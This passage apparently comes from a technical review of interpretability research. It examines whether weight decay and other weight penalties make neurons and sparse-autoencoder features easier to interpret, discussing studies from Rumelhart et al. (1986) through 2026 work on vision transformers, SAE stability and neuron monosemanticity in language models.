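In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$, rather than training a sparse model. They choose the factors to reproduce the matrix's outputs on sample text. Each unit between the two factors reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method matched the accuracy of transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparse activations. It needed less than 1% of the data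 that transcoders used, and its circuits usually needed fewer edges. It also worked when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and then trained the nonzero entries further.

Some dense models may not need a sparse replacement. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons.

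## Interpretability measured in networks trained with different weight decay

Developers usually train language models with weight decay, so if the neurons of ordinary dense models are readable, decay may be part of the reason. To test this, researchers would have to train the same network with different amounts of decay and measure how easy each version is to understand. Few have done this, although the belief that decay makes weights readable goes back to the 1980s.

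### Early claims about readable weights

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, of 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to name the right relative. Information about the person passed through a layer of six units, some of which came to encode properties that nobody had supplied, such as nationality and generation.

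After each update, the researchers shrank every weight by 0.2%. Late in training, this shrinkage balanced the push from the loss. Leaving momentum aside, each weight then satisfies

$$0.002\,|w|=\eta\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|.$$

The size of a weight is therefore proportional to how fast the error would rise if the weight shrank further. Weights that don't affect the error shrink toward zero, whereas without decay they would keep their random starting values and make any plot of the network harder to read. But the same proportionality holds in a unit that mixes nationality with generation, so it explains why the weights are easier to read but doesn't imply that the units are more selective.

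Hinton's *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010) also recommends weight decay partly for interpretability. A restricted Boltzmann machine uses a layer of hidden units to model the patterns in its data. According to the guide, shrinking useless weights makes each unit's pattern of weights smoother and easier to interpret, and an L1 penalty often confines the pattern to a small region of the image. The guide gives no measurements of these effects.

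In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues compared weight decay with training on noisy inputs. They trained autoencoders with 200 hidden units on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images and displayed each unit's weights as a picture. Without a penalty, the pictures looked random. With weight decay, some showed small blobs, and a wide range of decay strengths and learning rates produced nothing more interesting. When the researchers instead added random noise to the patches and trained the network to restore the originals, the units learned to detect edges at particular angles. Similarly, in bilinear image classifiers, noise made the patterns easier to recognise, while decay only reduced their number.

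Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured interpretability by counting the distinct concepts that a network's units detect, rather than judging the units by eye. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels that belong to objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they compared the regions where it was most active with the labelled regions for each concept. The unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two sets of regions covered. Rotating a layer's activations at random cut the number of distinct concepts with a detector by up to about 80%, even though a classifier could use the rotated layer just as well. The count therefore depends on rotation, which does not affect a squared penalty on a linear layer.

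Bau and colleagues also used the count to compare training methods. Changing the random starting weights had little effect. Training without dropout gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and batch normalisation lowered the count considerably. They did not vary weight decay, so their results cannot show whether it makes units more interpretable.

### Sixty-four vision transformers on traffic signs

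*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) reports on 64 small vision transformers (ViT-Tiny) trained on images of traffic signs, with weight decay and other training settings varied across them. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the models' activations. Of the settings they varied, weight decay had the largest influence on how the SAEs behaved.

One of their measures was cross-entropy recovery, which tests whether an SAE has kept the information that the model needs. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_0$ the loss with the activations removed, a common formula is

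$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}.$$

With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.2, recovery is $2.7/3.0=0.9$. Across the sweep, recovery in the deep layers was better where SAE features were more monosemantic and fewer were dead. This correlation is between the SAE's scores, so it does not by itself show that weight decay made the features more monosemantic.

A second sweep, with matched models that differed in weight decay, gave more direct evidence. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of features until weight decay passed a sharp threshold at about 0.01, above which they used diverse features.

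The usual measure of activation sparsity can miss this difference. An SAE that activates ten of its 1,000 features for each image is equally sparse whether it activates a different ten for a stop sign and a speed limit sign or the same ten for both. In the second case, only the strengths of the activations can distinguish the signs, and a list of the images that activate each feature is almost useless.

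This experiment measured the features that an SAE could extract from a network, while the toy experiments described earlier counted the features that a network stored. That difference may explain why the toy results, in which strong decay made autoencoders store fewer features, seem to conflict with this one. A model trained with little decay might represent many properties of traffic signs in a form that an SAE extracts poorly.

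The scale of the activations is one possible reason. Weight decay changes the size of the weights, which can change the size of the activations. If all activations double, the squared reconstruction error quadruples while an L1 penalty on the feature strengths doubles, so in an SAE with the same settings, the penalty is half as strong relative to the error. To rule this out, researchers can rescale the activations to a standard size before training the SAEs.

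The value of 0.01 probably won't carry over to other training runs. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that gets no gradient shrinks by about 18% over 20,000 steps if the decay is 0.01, and by about 86% if it is 0.1. In a run ten times as long, a decay of 0.01 would shrink the weight as much as 0.1 does here, so a threshold that depends on total decay would change. Stronger decay also makes the weights change direction faster, and a sweep over decay alone cannot separate that effect from the shrinkage.

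The models were also tiny, and the images covered a narrow range of subjects. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five larger ViT-B vision transformers. Differences between the five models accounted for most of the variation in SAE quality, though this result does not concern weight decay specifically. Their interpretability measures also gave conflicting results, so a sweep that reports only one of them could be misleading.

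### Other penalties with mixed results

Some training penalties organise a network without making its neurons easier to interpret. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* tests a loss that encourages spatial locality, similar in aim to the length-dependent L1 penalty of brain-inspired modular training. The researchers trained vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with different strengths of this loss. The loss concentrated the circuits responsible for the model's behaviour in spatial clusters, but the neurons did not become more monosemantic. Similarly, some of the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers contained nodes with several functions.

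Orthogonality penalties, which push a weight matrix to stretch all directions equally, have a related problem. Kim, in *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation*, compared five training methods on a grokking task, with 20 random seeds each. When tuned properly, all five generalised at about the same time, but the condition number of their weight matrices (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) was about 1.35 for the best method, 72 for ordinary training and over 335 for the worst.

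Kim recommends the best-conditioned method for interpretability research, among other uses. But a low condition number does not make neurons interpretable. A rotation matrix has the lowest possible condition number, 1, yet rotating a layer can make every neuron mix several factors.

### Weight penalties inside the sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also penalise the weights of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This leaves the model under study unchanged, so any improvement comes from how the SAE decomposes the same activations. The motivation is that SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. A feature that appears with one seed but not another may reflect the SAE's starting weights more than the model.

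In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L1 or L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. They first trained SAEs with 1,568 features on MNIST digits. To compare two seeds, they paired the features one to one by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a feature shared if the encoders and the decoders gave the same pairing and both similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the proportion of live features that were shared, where a feature is live if its encoder and decoder directions at least roughly agree.

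| SAE design | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder start from separate weights | 0% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Both start from the same weights, decoder directions fixed at length 1 | 1.7% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The penalties had little effect without the second design, which is common in recent SAE work. The advantage of L2 over L1 also depends on leaving out dead features. Of all features, including dead ones, 14.1% were shared under L1 and 12.5% under L2.

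Jedryszek and Crook then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the third layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They mainly used the TopK design, which keeps the $k$ strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. With an L2 penalty of 0.0001, about 35% of the living features were shared across three seeds, compared with less than 2% without a penalty. This held for all four values of $k$ they tested, from 40 to 320.

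However, most of the features died, leaving only 1,699 at $k=40$. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 shared features, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330. The number of reproducible features therefore rose perhaps two- or threefold, much less than the percentage did.

The penalty would explain the dead features if the SAE was trained with Adam, as is common. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty can shrink only the encoder weights. A feature with small encoder weights activates weakly and is rarely among the top $k$. When it isn't, only the penalty acts on its weights, so they keep shrinking, as those of the selective filters did in convolutional networks.

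### Explanations and steering

Stable features are not necessarily easier to understand, so Jedryszek and Crook ran two further tests at $k=40$. In the first, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second language model used it to predict when the feature would be active on other texts. In the second, they steered the model by adding five times the feature's decoder direction to its activations while it generated text. A language model then judged on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the output had moved towards the described concept, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success.

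| Measure | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Living features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled features with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Rank correlation between description score and steering success | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Among features with a valid description, description scores were about the same with and without the penalty, so by this measure the penalty did not make features more interpretable. With the penalty, more than a third of the sampled features had no valid description.

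The steering result also depends on these missing descriptions. Jedryszek and Crook steered each described feature on three prompts and left out the 115 without descriptions. If steering had failed on all 115, the success rate under the L2 penalty would be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, only slightly above 6.3%. The doubling therefore applies to features that someone can describe. That is still useful to a researcher who would pick such features anyway, though about seven in eight attempts to steer them failed.

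With the penalty, the description score better predicted whether steering would work. Jedryszek and Crook suggest that regularisation brings a feature's meaning closer to its effect. The correlation between the score and steering success is still too weak for the score to replace a steering test.

They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. An unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 features might learn much the same ones, but they have not tried it. One measurement supports this. If the penalty had improved steering by separating the feature directions, the surviving directions should overlap less, but at $k=40$ their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.042, almost the same as the 0.043 without a penalty. At $k=320$ the similarity fell from 0.035 to 0.028, but they did not test steering there.

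### Language models that adapt better

Han and colleagues varied the weight decay of language models over a wide range, mainly to study plasticity, the ability of a trained model to learn new tasks from further training. They pretrained each model on general text, then fine-tuned it on twelve tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety. The table gives the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss and the weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning on the six step-by-step reasoning tasks.

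| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every case, the weight decay that produced the best fine-tuned model was above the usual default of 0.1. In the longer OLMo-2 run, increasing decay from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved the fine-tuned model.

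Han and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations at the last token of a text. The probes were more accurate on models trained with stronger weight decay, and their accuracy was strongly correlated with performance after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues propose that when information is more accessible in a model, fine-tuning can adjust the existing representations to the task, with less need to learn new ones. But a layer can become easier to probe without any change in how many concepts a typical neuron mixes.

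They also found less overfitting as decay increased, with the gap between loss on new text and loss on training text shrinking steadily. A model that memorises less may have fewer features tied to particular passages, which would fit with decay removing memorised solutions in modular arithmetic. But we can't tell from the loss gap which features have disappeared.

Because weight decay interacts with the learning rate, Han and colleagues repeated the pretraining with several learning rates. Models with stronger decay still did better after fine-tuning. But the researchers did not match the effective learning rate at each step, so faster rotation of the weights could still explain the improvement.

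### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in language models are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

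These numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. They also describe individual poles, not whole neurons. A neuron with a different job for each sign is polysemantic even if both of its poles are clean. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

Cammarata attributes apparent polysemanticity to neurons extending their original function to related cases as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take the things it detects for an arbitrary mixture.

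The essay also discusses Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After architectural changes of a kind designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This directly tests the effect of architecture, but it doesn't show whether weight decay contributes, or whether the same architecture trained without decay would be as interpretable.

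In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron's output weights form a fixed vector, so whatever activates the neuron, it pushes the model along that vector, or in the opposite direction when its activation is negative. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the name "John" in text about the Gospel writer and in unrelated text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

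Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with earlier reports that single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the two measure different things. Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations in trained models by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, but did not test weight decay as a cause.

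Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also studied a finished model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Researchers could also describe the strong activations best. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

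This kind of sparsity varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion but have more active neurons for a researcher to explain. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share was 12% when the ranking included all active neurons, even the group that every token passes through, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

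None of these comparisons varies weight decay, and comparing with older models can't isolate its effect. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of their one-layer language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The higher figures in 2026 could be due to larger models, different architectures, or better tools for describing neurons.

Han and colleagues' models would allow a more direct test, because within each group they differ only in the decay used during pretraining. Researchers could describe a random sample of neurons in each model and check how well the descriptions predict activations on new text. They could also apply Shone and Dunlap's test to the neurons' outputs, and use Arora and colleagues' method for tracing circuits through neurons to count the neurons each model needs for a given task. If interpretability rose with decay on these measures, they could then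 match learning rates to test whether the shrinkage itself was responsible.
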